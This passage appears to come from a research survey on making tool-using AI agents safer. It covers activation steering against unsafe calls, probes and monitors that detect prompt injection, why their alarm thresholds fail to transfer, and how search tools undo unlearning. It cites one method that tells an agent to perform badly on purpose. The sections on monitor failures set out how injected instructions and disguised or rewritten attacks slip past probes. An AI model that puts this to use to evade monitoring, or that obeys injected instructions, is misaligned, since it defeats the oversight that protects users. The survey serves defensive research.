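Other directions determine which tool a model calls. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged the activations for two or three example requests per tool, which gave one vector for each tool. To switch a model from tool a to tool b, they added

d = (vector for tool b) − (vector for tool a)

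to the activations just before the model answered. With 15 invented tools, this made eight models name the intended tool in 56–78% of the 210 possible switches. On real software interfaces with newly worded requests, the success rate was 31–53%.

Some of this control is shallow, because the main experiment changed the activations at the last layer, where steering can affect only the first word the model writes. It couldn't switch a model from `get_weather` to `get_news`, since both names start with "get". At middle layers, the direction had more effect than one that only raised the score of the tool's name, which suggests that it captures part of the choice of tool. Wu and colleagues have not tested steering inside a running agent.

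Vectors like these could let a developer treat payments differently from email, but each new tool would need its own vector. They also can't distinguish safe from unsafe uses of the same tool, such as paying the supplier and paying an attacker.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that different tools have largely distinct representations. This seems to conflict with the three-tool result from some of the same researchers. Chen, Siu and colleagues had models write a heading before each step, such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". For each tool, they subtracted the average activation at the tool's heading from the average at the reasoning heading. The cosine similarities between the three tools' vectors ranged from 0.32 to 0.64.

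These cosines don't show whether a vector fitted on one tool would work on another, because all three vectors share the reasoning average, which alone makes them similar. If the averages for reasoning and for each tool were unrelated and equally large, the cosine between any two vectors would be 0.5. The study also used each vector only on its own tool, so it didn't test whether the vector for code would suppress searches.

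It did test a change of format, using Llama-3.1-8B on maths questions. A direction fitted on headings removed 63.9% of tool calls when the model wrote its actions as structured text, like the `grep` call in the toner errand. A direction fitted on structured text removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used headings. Developers may therefore need to retest a direction when they move the same tools to different agent software.

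### Fewer calls or safer calls

Suppressing calls and making them safer are different goals. None of the directions described so far came from a contrast between safe and unsafe calls, so their wide transfer doesn't show that safety transfers.

Chen and colleagues measured how indiscriminate suppression affects accuracy. On maths questions, steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per question, but accuracy fell only from 51% to 48.3%, so most of the lost calls were evidently unnecessary. On questions that required up-to-date information, calls fell from 2.05 to 1.50 and accuracy from 56% to 45%. Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points of accuracy on the same questions even though it made as many calls as before, so steering may also reduce accuracy in ways other than suppressing calls.

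*ASA* (2026) steers more selectively, using a probe to determine when to steer. The steered model made more of the calls a task needed and fewer unnecessary ones, but this too measures competence rather than safety.

Steering can also appear to target unsafe calls when it treats every call alike. Suppose a model calls a tool whenever an internal score is above zero, and steering lowers every score by 4. Four harmful requests score 1, 2, 3 and 6, because the model is partly inclined to refuse them. Four harmless requests score 5, 7, 8 and 9, because they plainly need a tool. Steering stops three of the four harmful calls and none of the harmless ones. But it would also stop a harmless call with a score of 2, perhaps on a request that mentions medical records. A test that includes only obviously harmless requests would not detect this problem.

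### Steering against unsafe calls

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, fitted directions on unsafe calls themselves. They used scenarios from *Lumen-bench*, the set of unethical workplace requests described earlier, and sampled four answers to each. Each scenario's activation then received a weight according to how often the answers contained an unsafe call:

d ∝ average of (share of unsafe answers − average share) × activation

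If a quarter of answers are unsafe on average, a scenario with two unsafe answers out of four has a weight of +0.25, and a scenario with no unsafe answers has −0.25. Subtracting d should therefore make unsafe calls less likely. The researchers fitted the directions on 35 scenarios in five languages and tested them on 40 other scenarios.

The researchers first counted the unsafe calls that models proposed in a single answer. They then ran the same interventions on SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents), a benchmark with 400 tasks in 16 simulated environments. In SODA the tools run, and a task counts as unsafe only if a harmful action succeeds. The percentages below are for steering directions fitted using labels from a compressed copy of each model. Labels from each model's own answers gave similar results.

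| Model | Test | Unsafe without steering | Unsafe with steering | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Proposed calls | 69.5% | 44.3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Executed SODA tasks | 59.5% | 41.5% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Proposed calls | 20.6% | 15.0% | 27% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Executed SODA tasks | 33.3% | 32.8% | 2% |

Most of the protection carried over to executed tasks in Llama, with a transfer ratio of about 0.83, but almost none did in Ministral, where the small reduction on SODA was not statistically significant. The researchers used a steering strength for Ministral that was a sixteenth of Llama's, on each model's own scale, which may partly explain the difference. They didn't test suppression on a third model, Qwen3.5-9B, because it made no relevant calls in the runs used to choose a strength.

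Transfer between languages was also partial. In Llama, a direction fitted in one language cut unsafe calls by 44 percentage points in that language and by an average of 20 points in the other four. Transfer to a larger model worked better. The researchers used harmless prompts to learn a mapping between the activations of the 8B and 70B Llama models, then converted the direction with it. Unsafe calls in the larger model fell from 48.4% to 13.0%.

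*PRISM* keeps related requests together when dividing scenarios between fitting and testing, but it doesn't reserve any kind of tool for testing. SODA has its own tools, but its tasks, number of turns and scoring also differ. Its results aren't broken down by action type, so a direction could work on database edits and fail on email without this showing in the average.

The interventions had little measured effect on ordinary tool use. Accuracy on 914 harmless tasks that required a tool changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points across all the study's main interventions, including some designed to increase unsafe calls. For suppression alone, the range was −2.52 to 0. The changes were small partly because the researchers had ruled out any intervention strength that lowered accuracy by more than five points on a separate set of such tasks. They didn't test harmless tasks in SODA, where an agent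 has to work through several steps.

A control experiment in the study makes the results harder to interpret. Bonás and colleagues refitted the directions using the label "any tool call" instead of "unsafe call", so even a harmless lookup counted. The new directions were almost identical to the old ones, with cosine similarities above 0.99 in all three smaller models. Subtracting them also worked about as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe proposed calls fell by 28 points with the new directions and by 25–27 points with the old ones.

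This doesn't prove that the original directions only suppress tool use. Both versions came from harmful requests, where making a call usually means complying and making none usually means refusing. The two labels therefore nearly coincide, so either direction could represent refusal, a general reluctance to call tools, or a mixture. Llama still made a call on 903 of the 914 harmless tasks, down from 911. This fits refusal, but it also fits the threshold example above, because these tasks plainly needed a tool.

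The size of the effect also depends on which model judges the calls. For Llama-3.1-70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed on 59% of the 952 candidate calls. Suppression cut the rate of unsafe calls by 38.6 percentage points according to Claude's labels, but by only 12.4 according to Grok's. The relative reductions are much closer, at 72% and 68%, so the judges disagreed mainly about how many calls were unsafe without steering. No human checked any of these labels, and a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the SODA results.

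### Steering an agent in the shell

*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act through shell commands. A probe reads the activations before each command, and steering begins only if the probe flags the step as harmful. Most harmless commands should therefore go through unchanged, provided the probe rarely raises false alarms. The steering changes only the ten activations, out of thousands at one layer, that most affect the probe's output.

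Steering reduced attack success on commands from held-out malicious tasks from 86.0% to 13.4%, averaged across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An earlier steering method left it at about 63%. But 18.5% of the steered outputs repeated themselves or stopped mid-sentence, compared with 2.2% without steering. These averages don't show how many of the prevented attacks ended in such a breakdown instead of a refusal. The test was also small, with at most a few dozen steps per model.

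The reduction cannot be credited to the direction alone. At each flagged step, a second model tries about eight steering strengths on average and rates the resulting commands for safety and usefulness. The agent then uses the best one. Choosing the best of several commands could reduce harm even with a mediocre direction. A fair comparison would test random directions with the same number of attempts.

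In one test, Luo and colleagues gave the Qwen agent harmless tasks but placed malicious instructions in what it read from its environment. Steering at the point where the instructions appeared cut attack success from 86.7% to 6.7%, with no breakdowns. This 92% relative reduction is close to the 95% reduction on direct malicious requests. The steering therefore transferred to the new threat, but the complete defence did not, because the probe didn't reliably flag these steps and the researchers had to apply the steering themselves. All of this took place in the shell, so it doesn't show whether the steering would work for email or payments.

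### The missing experiment

To find out whether safety steering carries over between action types, researchers could fit a direction on shell commands and test it unchanged on email and payments. The choice of contrast is crucial. A direction for calling tools comes from

r_call = (mean activation before a call) − (mean activation before a text answer)

and a direction for unsafe calls should come from

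r_unsafe = (mean activation before an unsafe call) − (mean activation before a safe call)

Both groups in the second contrast end in a tool call, so the general tendency to use tools should largely cancel out. The shell tasks should come in pairs that use the same command, such as deleting a folder the user asked the agent to delete and deleting one the user asked it to keep. This prevents the direction from merely detecting suspicious commands. The fitting data should also exclude commands that send mail or move money, since a shell can do both.

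The researchers would choose the layer and steering strength using only shell tasks, then keep both fixed. The email and payment tasks also need matching pairs. In one pair, the agent could send a receipt to a colleague or to an outsider whose address appears on a web page. In another, it could pay the supplier the user named or an account named in a doctored invoice.

The score for unsafe calls must be separate from the score for correct harmless ones. The next table gives invented results for payments.

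| Outcome | Unsafe versions that end in an unsafe payment | Safe versions that end in the correct payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 40% | 90% |
| Steering suppresses all payments | 16% | 36% |
| Steering makes payments safer | 16% | 88% |
| Steering doesn't transfer | 39% | 89% |

A test that counted only unsafe payments would give the second and third rows the same score, a 60% relative reduction. Testers should also record whether the agent stopped or found a permitted way to finish the task.

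Three comparisons would help interpret the result. Steering along r_call, at a strength that prevents as many harmless calls as r_unsafe does, would show whether r_unsafe does more than suppress calls in general. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how much any disturbance helps. Steering along a direction refitted on payments would show how much protection is possible there, which would help distinguish a failure of transfer from a failure of steering in general.

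The test sets would have to be larger than those in most of these studies. With 100 harmful tasks per action type, an unsafe rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and 400 tasks would halve that margin. An easier first step would be to divide the *PRISM* scenarios by tool instead of by family of requests, then fit the direction on some tools and test it on the rest.

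## Probes that read a model's activations for unsafe actions

Probes can often detect injected instructions even when the agent uses tools absent from the training data. Predicting whether the agent will obey those instructions is harder, and the tests of this on new tools include very few unsafe actions. An alarm threshold can stop working on a new type of action even if the probe still ranks unsafe cases above safe ones.

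### Training a probe on an agent's runs

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran each model as an agent on AgentDojo, using six kinds of attack and four system prompts. Each point where the agent was about to respond became one example, labeled 1 if the latest tool output contained injected text and 0 otherwise. In the toner errand, the point after the agent reads the stock file would be labeled 0, and the point after it reads a supplier's doctored page would be labeled 1.

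The probe reads the activations h at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It computes

score = w · h + b

and converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The reading point matters because the signal weakened once the model had written its tool call. Reading early also leaves time to intervene. When Dong and colleagues used the probe to decide when to insert a short warning into the model's reasoning, attack success on difficult AgentDojo settings fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B.

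Dong and colleagues trained the probes on the Slack and workspace suites and tested them on banking and travel, with new attacks and system prompts. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across models. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results. Still, a probe for Qwen3-8B also scored 0.965 on examples from two other agent benchmarks.

A probe also needs a threshold for raising alarms. One approach is to choose the threshold that flags a fixed share of harmless cases, such as 5%. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the one that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are among requests to Gemini.

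### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Suppose a probe's scores on shell commands follow two bell curves, one for safe commands with a mean of 0 and one for unsafe commands with a mean of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of safe commands and Φ(2 − 1.645) = 64% of unsafe ones, where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z.

The next table shows what happens if the scores change on payments but the threshold stays the same.

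| Scores on payments | Safe mean | Unsafe mean | AUROC | Safe cases flagged | Unsafe cases caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as on shell commands | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| Every score 1 lower | −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 26% |
| Every score 1 higher | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% |
| Gap half as large | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% |

AUROC depends only on how the scores compare with each other, so shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change it. The second and fourth rows have the same catch rate but need different fixes. If every score is 1 lower, moving the threshold to 0.645 restores the original performance, and finding that threshold requires only harmless payments. If the gap has shrunk, no threshold can restore the original performance.

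Both problems occur in practice. Chen and colleagues' probe, trained on models' safety judgements, was less accurate on the models' choices of tool. Simple recalibration recovered much of the lost accuracy, so part of the problem was the threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for harmful requests. Probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two of its successors, but a threshold set on one dataset didn't carry over to another. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

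### Detecting the conversation instead of the injection

A high AUROC doesn't show what a probe has detected. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) replaced the probe with a classifier that used neither the model's activations nor the words of the conversation, but seven numbers describing the agent's position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of probes trained with Dong and colleagues' method.

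The harmless examples in the usual test come from other moments in attacked conversations. Injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and lengthen the tool output, so a probe can score well by detecting those features. Dong and colleagues argued that larger training sets reduce the reliance on such shortcuts, because the gap between training and held-out performance narrows. But a shortcut that also works on the held-out data wouldn't widen that gap.

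Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. They also wrote harmless look-alikes, which were innocent notices formatted like the attack. They then added the twins and look-alikes to the training data and repeated the test. The table shows medians for six open models, with probes trained on two AgentDojo applications and tested on the other two. Flagging rates use the default probability threshold of 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

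| Result in new applications | Usual training | With clean twins and look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, attacks against clean twins | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 94% | 10% |
| Attacks without special formatting flagged | 95% | 58% |
| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the training applications | 80% | 82% |
| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the new application | 87% | 74% |

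The usual probes rank most attacks above their clean twins, so they detect something about the injection. Their main weakness is false alarms. The new training data greatly reduced these, although part of the improvement came from fitting the classifier differently. With the new classifier and the old data, the probes flagged 39% of clean twins.

The drop from 95% to 58% on attacks without special formatting resembles the second row of the threshold example. The retrained probes ranked these attacks better than the usual probes did (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78), but their scores were lower overall in new applications, so fewer attacks scored above the default threshold.

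The threshold carried over even less well for a filter that read only the words of the latest tool output. The filter caught 87% of successful attacks in new applications when its threshold was set on the new application's harmless traffic, but only 38% when the threshold came from the training applications. The threshold from the training applications worked much better for the retrained probes than for this filter, which is an advantage of reading activations.

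### Three ways into a computer-use agent

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tests whether a probe fitted on injections from one entry point works on injections from another. The experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read screenshots, on 80 recorded web tasks. The malicious instruction appeared on a banner drawn over the screenshot, in the accessibility text (the page description that screen readers use) or in a tool's output.

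| Entry point | AUROC, probe trained on this entry point | AUROC, probe trained on the other two | AUROC, four numbers about the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.614 |
| Accessibility text | 0.705 | 0.592 | 1.000 |
| Tool output | 0.771 | 0.752 | 1.000 |

A probe trained on the two text entry points was no better than guessing on banners. The score for transfer to tool outputs was much better, at 0.752, and almost matched that of a probe trained on tool outputs, but both probes may have detected only that the prompt contained extra text. When Li and colleagues replaced the malicious text with harmless text of about the same length, the probes trained on each text entry point usually gave the harmless version the higher score.

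The perfect scores in the last column are less informative than they seem because one of the four numbers is the difference in length between the prompt and the same prompt without an attack. That difference is zero for every clean case, and a deployed monitor wouldn't have the clean version for comparison.

The near-perfect result on banners was also misleading. The probe could not distinguish malicious banners from gibberish in the same style (AUROC 0.489) and was only somewhat better at distinguishing them from harmless instructions (0.718), so it seems to have responded largely to the presence and style of banner text. All of these comparisons are imprecise because there were only 20 test tasks. For example, the 95% interval for transfer to tool outputs runs from 0.616 to 0.887.

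### Reading an injection and obeying it

Even a probe that detects injections perfectly may not predict what the agent will do next. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, distinguishes exposure, where the agent has read injected text, from commitment, where it goes on to make an unsafe tool call. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and AgentDojo's workspace suite. Of the 280 cases, 40 contained no attack, 99 contained an attack that the model didn't follow, and 141 ended in an unsafe call. Each run had three steps, and any unsafe call came at the third.

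Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the unsafe call, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model ignored the attack. The probe separated those 99 cases from the clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but it was much worse at separating obeyed from ignored attacks before the call (AUROC 0.672).

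A single overall AUROC can conceal this problem. Imagine a probe that detects exposure perfectly but can only guess whether the model will obey. Its AUROC for unsafe cases against all others in Sinha's data would be

(99 × 0.5 + 40 × 1) ÷ 139 = 0.64

With 1,000 clean cases instead of 40, the same calculation gives 0.95. Adding easy comparisons would make the probe look excellent without making it any better at predicting unsafe calls.

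Sinha then retrained the probes on attacked cases only, to separate obeyed attacks from ignored ones. A logistic probe, similar to the one Dong and colleagues used, reached an AUROC of 0.853. A text classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.855 on the same cases, so reading the activations had no advantage here. When cases from the same user task stayed together in either the training set or the test set, the scores fell to 0.795 for the probe and 0.780 for the text classifier.

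The results changed when Sinha tested the same classifiers on other attack wordings and on travel tools. The centroid probe in the table compares a case's activations with the average activations of the two training groups.

| Method | AUROC, workspace | AUROC, four new attack wordings | AUROC, travel tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centroid probe | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
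| Word-frequency classifier | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Model's own forecast | 0.615 | 0.442 | 0.641 |

The logistic probe fitted the workspace data better than the centroid probe but transferred much worse to travel, so choosing between them on workspace results alone would have meant picking the wrong one. The centroid probe's lead on travel is encouraging but uncertain, because only 15 of the 140 attacks led to an unsafe call, and Sinha singled out this probe after seeing the results.

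Score levels also differed between the two new test sets. When Sinha combined the sets, the centroid probe's AUROC was 0.724, lower than on either set alone. A single threshold would therefore have worked less well than a separate one for each set.

The usual training method also produced probes that detected different things in different models. Mistral-7B's probe predicted commitment fairly well (0.835) but tended to score clean cases higher than cases where the model ignored the attack. OLMo-2-7B's probe detected both exposure and commitment. Training only on attacked cases worked in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.912 for the logistic probe.

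Dong and colleagues' probes detect when an agent reads a malicious page, before it makes any payment or sends any email. That may be enough for some defences, and it may make the probes easier to transfer between action types than probes for particular unsafe actions. However, they offer no protection when the user asks for something harmful or when the agent makes a dangerous mistake by itself.

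### Probes for wrong tool calls

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next tool call would be wrong. They used three models and all four AgentDojo suites, and trained only on runs without attacks. They then tested whether the probes could detect errors in new tasks, with and without attacks.

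On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.695 without attacks and 0.702 under prompt injection, but it fell to 0.431, worse than guessing, under "system override" attacks. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each word of its tool call scored 0.758 under the same attacks. The uncertainty measure needs the finished text of the call, while the probe reads the activations before the model writes it, but software could use either to stop the call before it runs.

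This was the study's worst result. Only six of 72 comparisons between probes and simpler measures were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and all six involved this model and this attack. The labels also covered any incorrect call, including harmless ones, so the experiment tests error detection more than safety.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports more encouraging results for errors that occur without an attacker. It found that probes on middle layers could detect kinds of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data. Bhandari and Lingthep used the last layer, which may have put their probes at a disadvantage.

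### More favourable results

Jiao and Anderson provide some of the best evidence that activations contain information about unsafe tool use beyond what is obvious from the text. They took pairs of agent runs with identical messages and actions, and changed only the description of the tool the agent called. Three guard models' verdicts were no better than chance at identifying the unsafe run, but a direction in the activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models. Accuracy fell to near chance when they made the same edit to a tool the agent didn't use, so the direction probably didn't just detect the edit.

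They then trained a monitor, TACIT, on six benchmarks of agent runs. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages performance on safe and unsafe runs and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Monitor | Macro-F1, all six benchmarks in training | Macro-F1, tested benchmark left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TACIT, linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers combined | 86.2 | 65.7 |
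| Best existing guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |

TACIT still led on unfamiliar benchmarks, but it lost most of its advantage. On a second backbone, Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored only 58.3 in this test, below the best guard. The benchmarks differ in their tools, agents and definitions of "unsafe", so the drop can't be attributed to action type alone. Macro-F1 also depends on the threshold, so recalibration might recover some of the loss. TACIT reads a completed run, so it is useful for audits but can't stop an action such as a payment before it happens.

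David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved transfer by adding a short instruction that told the model to classify the user's message. They read the activations with the instruction in place, then removed it so that it didn't affect the answer. They tested this on 13 datasets of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chat, leaving a different one out of training each time. On average, the instruction raised AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen.

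Surprisingly, asking the model to classify messages as "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking whether they were malicious. On Gemma, the added instruction seemed to align the directions for malicious inputs from different sources, and transfer between action types would require this kind of alignment. But the test used different kinds of input without changing the tools, and the instruction improved only the ranking, so the probe would still need recalibrating.

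Kramár and colleagues' probes for Gemini show how much a probe's design can matter. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of cyberattack requests placed in very long prompts, because averaging dilutes the signal. If 1,000 words score 5 and the other 899,000 score −1, the average is about −0.99. The probe the researchers selected uses the score of the highest-scoring short passage. It missed only 3% of these requests, despite being trained only on short prompts.

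Taking the highest score creates the opposite risk, because a longer text has more chances to contain a suspicious passage. Two of the other designs flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. A similar problem could affect agents, since a web page usually contains far more text than a payment confirmation. The selected probe was less reliable on other changes, missing 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. All of these tests concern requests for help with cyberattacks, not actions by an agent.

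### When an alarm is reliable enough to use

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines what else a probe needs before its alarms are usable. In the AgentDojo experiment, Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times after reading an injection, and the probes predicted which attempts would carry out the attack. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

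This is possible because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe attempts with the highest scores. Thresholds can also produce more false alarms than intended. Two other monitors, set to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, produced them in 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao used separate tasks to set and test the thresholds, but the tools were the same, so a threshold can stop working as intended even when the type of action doesn't change.

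The unit of counting matters too. If a probe has a false-positive rate p each time it reads a safe run, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n readings is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is about 40%. An action type that takes many steps, such as browsing, may therefore need a stricter threshold for each step than one that takes a single call.

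Setting a strict threshold also requires enough harmless examples. Suppose a developer places the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If the threshold's actual false-positive rate were 5%, the chance that all m cases scored at or below it would be 0.95ᵐ. This chance first falls below 5% at m = 59, so the developer needs at least that many cases to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%. On a second benchmark, based on business software used through a browser, the probe's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to support a threshold for a false-positive rate of either 5% or 10%.

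The 59 cases must also resemble the actions that the probe will monitor. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor with a threshold set for 5% false alarms wrongly flagged 2.7% of all safe cases but 14.3% of safe Slack cases. To keep false alarms under the same limit for every action type, a developer needs enough harmless examples of each.

### Which tests changed the tools

The table classifies the main experiments by what was new when researchers tested the probe.

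| Study | What the probe should detect | What was new in the test | Kind of transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | Injected text | Banking and travel tools, attacks, system prompts | Tool to tool, with other changes |
| Kale and Vishwanath | Injected text | Two of the four applications | Tool to tool |
| Sinha | A coming unsafe call | Travel tools, or attack wordings | Tool to tool; threat to threat |
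| Li and colleagues | Injected content | Entry point | Threat to threat |
| Bhandari and Lingthep | A wrong tool call | Tasks and types of attack | Threat to threat |
| Jiao and Anderson | An unsafe run | A whole benchmark | Several changes at once |
| Chen and colleagues | A forbidden action | Families of scenarios, and choosing instead of judging | Judgement to action |
| David and Fomin | A malicious input | A whole dataset | Between inputs, with no change of tools |
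| Kramár and colleagues | A request for a cyberattack | Length and disguise of the request | Between inputs, with no change of tools |
| Gao | A coming unsafe action | Tasks | New examples only |

Other results are narrower still. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that a probe flagged about 75.5% of the cases in which a model failed to call a necessary tool, but these cases came from the same dataset as the probe's training examples. Nawal and colleagues also tested a monitor, but only with their web-fetching tool, and left messaging, payments and code execution to future work.

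Only Sinha's travel test isolates whether a probe for unsafe calls works on tools it wasn't fitted on, and it has just 15 unsafe cases. Sinha also ran 144 attacks on the banking suite and 105 on Slack, but the model made no unsafe calls in either, so those suites can show whether a probe raises false alarms but not whether it catches unsafe payments or messages.

The zero for Slack probably reflects Sinha's method, because Gao found unsafe attempts there with the same model. Sinha recorded only the model's most likely next call, whereas Gao sampled ten attempts and let each one continue. Repeated sampling might produce enough unsafe payments for a proper test. A more vulnerable model would also help, since injections on the banking suite often succeeded in Sakib and colleagues' tests. Researchers would need to be able to read that model's activations.

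## Unlearning in models that can use tools

Unlike steering and probes, unlearning usually changes a model's weights, but a model that can no longer recall a fact can often still look it up with a tool and repeat it. In the main experiment with working search tools, unlearning lost more than half of its measured effect.

### What unlearning changes

Most unlearning methods use two sets of examples, a forget set and a retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the answers in the forget set less likely. Training on the retain set limits the damage to everything else.

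Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version. If p is the probability that the model now gives to a forgotten answer, and p₀ is the probability before unlearning, NPO minimises the average of

−(2 ÷ β) × log σ(−β log(p ÷ p₀))

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The pressure to lower log p is 2σ(β log(p ÷ p₀)), which starts at 1 and weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.2, it falls to about 0.4 once the answer is a thousand times less likely. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, which can damage the model.

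Both methods lower the probability of an answer given a question. Neither trains the model on prompts where the question is followed by a web page containing the answer. Copying a fact from a page is also a general ability that unlearning is supposed to leave intact.

Ideally, an unlearned model would match one retrained without the forget set. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) argues that matching that model can require learning new features as well as suppressing old ones. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argued early on that even a perfect match may not keep the information from the model, which can read it in its prompt or work it out from harmless knowledge that remains.

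Further training can also rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER*. They instead suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, and relearning it then took over 20 times as much training text as it did after data filtering alone. However, an agent with a search tool can look up a removed fact without any retraining.

### Knowledge, skills and dispositions

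Safety work on unlearning has mostly targeted knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) proposed unlearning as a safety measure and supplied multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The unlearning method it introduced also lowered accuracy in related subjects such as introductory virology.

More recent work still uses these questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reduced a model's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting its activations, without changing its weights. With four options, guessing alone scores 25%, as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes. If the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly, the share it knows is

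(accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

which fell from about 24% to 2%. But an agent attempting a cyberattack doesn't have to answer from memory. It can read documentation, run a command and learn from the error message.

A skill is the ability to carry out a procedure, such as operating a particular tool. In *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) introduced a method for making a model forget how to use a tool, for example when the tool has a security flaw.

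In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call their method unlearning, but the underlying model keeps its abilities. The method changes only the agent's disposition, meaning its tendency to use knowledge or skills in particular situations. The researchers delete the agent's stored memories of a place or task and add a prompt that steers it away from that place or task. To make the agent "forget" a whole environment, they tell it to perform badly there on purpose.

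Preventing many unsafe actions requires changing the agent's disposition. In the toner errand, paying an attacker takes the same knowledge and skill as paying the supplier, so removing either would also prevent the legitimate payment. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) found a similar problem in chat when it studied how unlearning some harmful topics affects others. Unlearning worked poorly on harms not tied to explicit knowledge, such as biased output from a request to sort profiles by nationality.

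### Facts that return through search

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen models forget facts about famous people or the contents of the *Harry Potter* books. They then asked the models about this material, with and without access to tools. The tools included web search and local databases that held the forgotten material, so the answers were easy to find.

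The score for people is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. The score for books measures how much of the content the model was meant to forget it can still supply. The table shows results for NPO, and lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Material and model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, tools | Unlearned, tools | Unlearned plus second stage, tools |
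| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 22.4 |
| People, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| People, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| People, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |

With tools, the unlearned 4B model's scores rose from 9.7 to 29.8 on books and from 44.6 to 68.6 on people. Putting the model in the agent software without tools accounted for 1.2 points of the rise on people, and enabling the tools added the other 22.8.

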